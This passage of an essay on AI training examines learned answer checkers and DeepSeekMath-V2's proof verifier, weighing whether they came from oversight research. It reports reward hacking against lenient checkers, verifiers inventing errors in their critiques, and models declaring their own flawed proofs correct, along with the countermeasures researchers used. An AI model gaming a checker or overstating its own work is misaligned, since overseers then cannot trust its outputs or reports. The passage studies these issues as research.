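| Small network trained to compare answers (1.5B) | 82.7% | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B with instructions | 95.2% | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of checker made a difference of less than 2 points with simple answers and 22 points with complicated ones. The large network brought gains even on competition problems with numerical answers. For example, the model's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 10.2% to 24.0% after training on Principia.

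The small network's result is the most surprising. The network judged the disputed cases far better than the program did, yet the model trained with it finished below its starting score. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that even a slightly imperfect verifier can spoil a training run. The kind of imperfection probably matters more than the amount. In the disputed cases, about 17% of the answers the small network accepted were wrong, compared with 3% for GPT-OSS-120B, and a model can learn to produce more of whatever a lenient checker accepts. But Aggarwal and colleagues don't show what the failing model wrote, so this explanation is a guess.

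The comparison has another weakness, because GPT-OSS-120B both supplied the answer keys and graded responses against them. It may therefore have been especially good at recognizing its own notation. The gains on other developers' tests suggest that this wasn't the main reason for its success.

This is good evidence that learned verifiers can raise capabilities where programs fail, as the narrow reading says, but poor evidence that research on verifiers was responsible. The best checker was a general-purpose model following instructions. On the disputed cases, even Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, agreed with people slightly more often (92.3%) than a specialized 32-billion-parameter verifier did (91.7%). The ability to compare answers seems to have come with general ability. Every checker in the experiment also had the answer key, so none was doing what oversight researchers mean by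 oversight.

In a closer case from the same work, Aggarwal and colleagues trained a language model to judge responses, rewarding it on tasks where they could check its verdicts, and then used its judgements to train a second model. They report that this worked better than conventional reward models or rule-based checks, including on instructions without a reference answer. A judge trained on the second model's own responses also did better than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. They present the method as a single recipe for training models on both easy and hard tasks, so their stated aim was to improve capability.

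### A learned verifier for proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) removed the answer key. DeepSeek wanted a model that could write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. The company had left proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning, and proof checkers like Lean work only on proofs written in a formal language.

DeepSeek started from the observation that people can find mistakes in a proof without knowing the correct one. It collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete proof scored 1, a mostly sound one 0.5 and a fundamentally flawed one 0. A language model then learned to write a critique of a proof and give it a score, with a reward of

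1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

provided that the critique had the right layout. If the expert gave a proof 0.5 and the verifier gave it 1, the verifier earned 0.5.

A verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invented the errors in its critique. DeepSeek therefore had experts grade the critiques too, and trained a *meta-verifier* to judge whether the errors in a critique were real and justified the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier, without making the scores less accurate.

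The finished verifier supplied the reward for training a model to write proofs. That model also had to assess its own work, and its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a mark for the self-assessment. The mark depended on how close the model came to the verifier's score and on whether its criticisms were sound. If the criticisms earn full marks, the rewards are as follows:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
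| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

DeepSeek gave a model that failed at a proof more reward for admitting the failure than for claiming success. It added this rule because a model asked to check its own proof in the same response tended to declare it correct, even when the separate verifier easily found mistakes.

As the proofs improved, the verifier needed harder examples. DeepSeek ran it many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check any errors it found. A proof received a low score if the meta-verifier upheld enough critiques that gave it that score, and a score of 1 if the meta-verifier confirmed no errors. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and DeepSeek reports that the resulting labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

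The resulting model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the result doesn't depend on trusting the verifier. But it reflects how the model was run as well as how it was trained. For each hard problem, the model wrote 64 proofs with 64 critiques apiece and revised the best of them for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek don't report how the same model would have done without the verifier's rewards, so it's unknown how much of the success came from them.

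Ten months earlier, DeepSeek had written that a model-based process reward inevitably leads to reward hacking. The proof verifier is a neural network that reads every step, though it isn't a process reward model in the usual sense because it gives one score to the whole proof. DeepSeek apparently made it reliable enough by retraining it as the proof writer improved and by checking its criticisms.

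### Do these verifiers descend from oversight research?

The narrow reading fits *DeepSeekMath-V2* much better than R1. A learned verifier scored proofs that had no answer key, and a model trained against it became very good at writing them. The case also resembles what the late-stage argument predicted, since expert labels became slow and expensive as the proofs improved, and DeepSeek therefore found a way to do without them.

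The method also looks like oversight research, and a reader who saw only the description of the verifier might well assume that a safety team had designed it. Training models to criticize answers is a standard technique in the field, and using a second model to check the criticisms is a natural extension of it.

But the paper doesn't cite Lightman and colleagues' work on judging steps or any other oversight research. It names other mathematical systems as precedents, including Google DeepMind's Deep Think, which had reached a gold-medal score at the Olympiad by reasoning in ordinary language. DeepSeek took that score to show that language models could verify difficult proofs.

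The missing citations don't prove that oversight research had no influence. Zhihong Shao was the first author of both *DeepSeekMath* and *DeepSeekMath-V2*, and the earlier paper discussed Lightman and colleagues' data and weak-to-strong generalization at some length. The team knew this research and may have absorbed ideas that it no longer thought to credit. Still, DeepSeek had an obvious reason to build the verifier, because rewards for final answers had stopped being useful on competitions that its models could nearly master. That need came directly from its capabilities work, which fits Christiano's argument that somebody will develop a valuable technique whether or not safety researchers do.

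A critic could reply that oversight research made the verifier arrive sooner, even if it would have come eventually. These papers don't show when it would have arrived without that research. Capabilities research could also help oversight research from now on. A verifier that invents errors to justify a correct score is a problem for anyone who wants AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems, and DeepSeek has published a method for reducing it.
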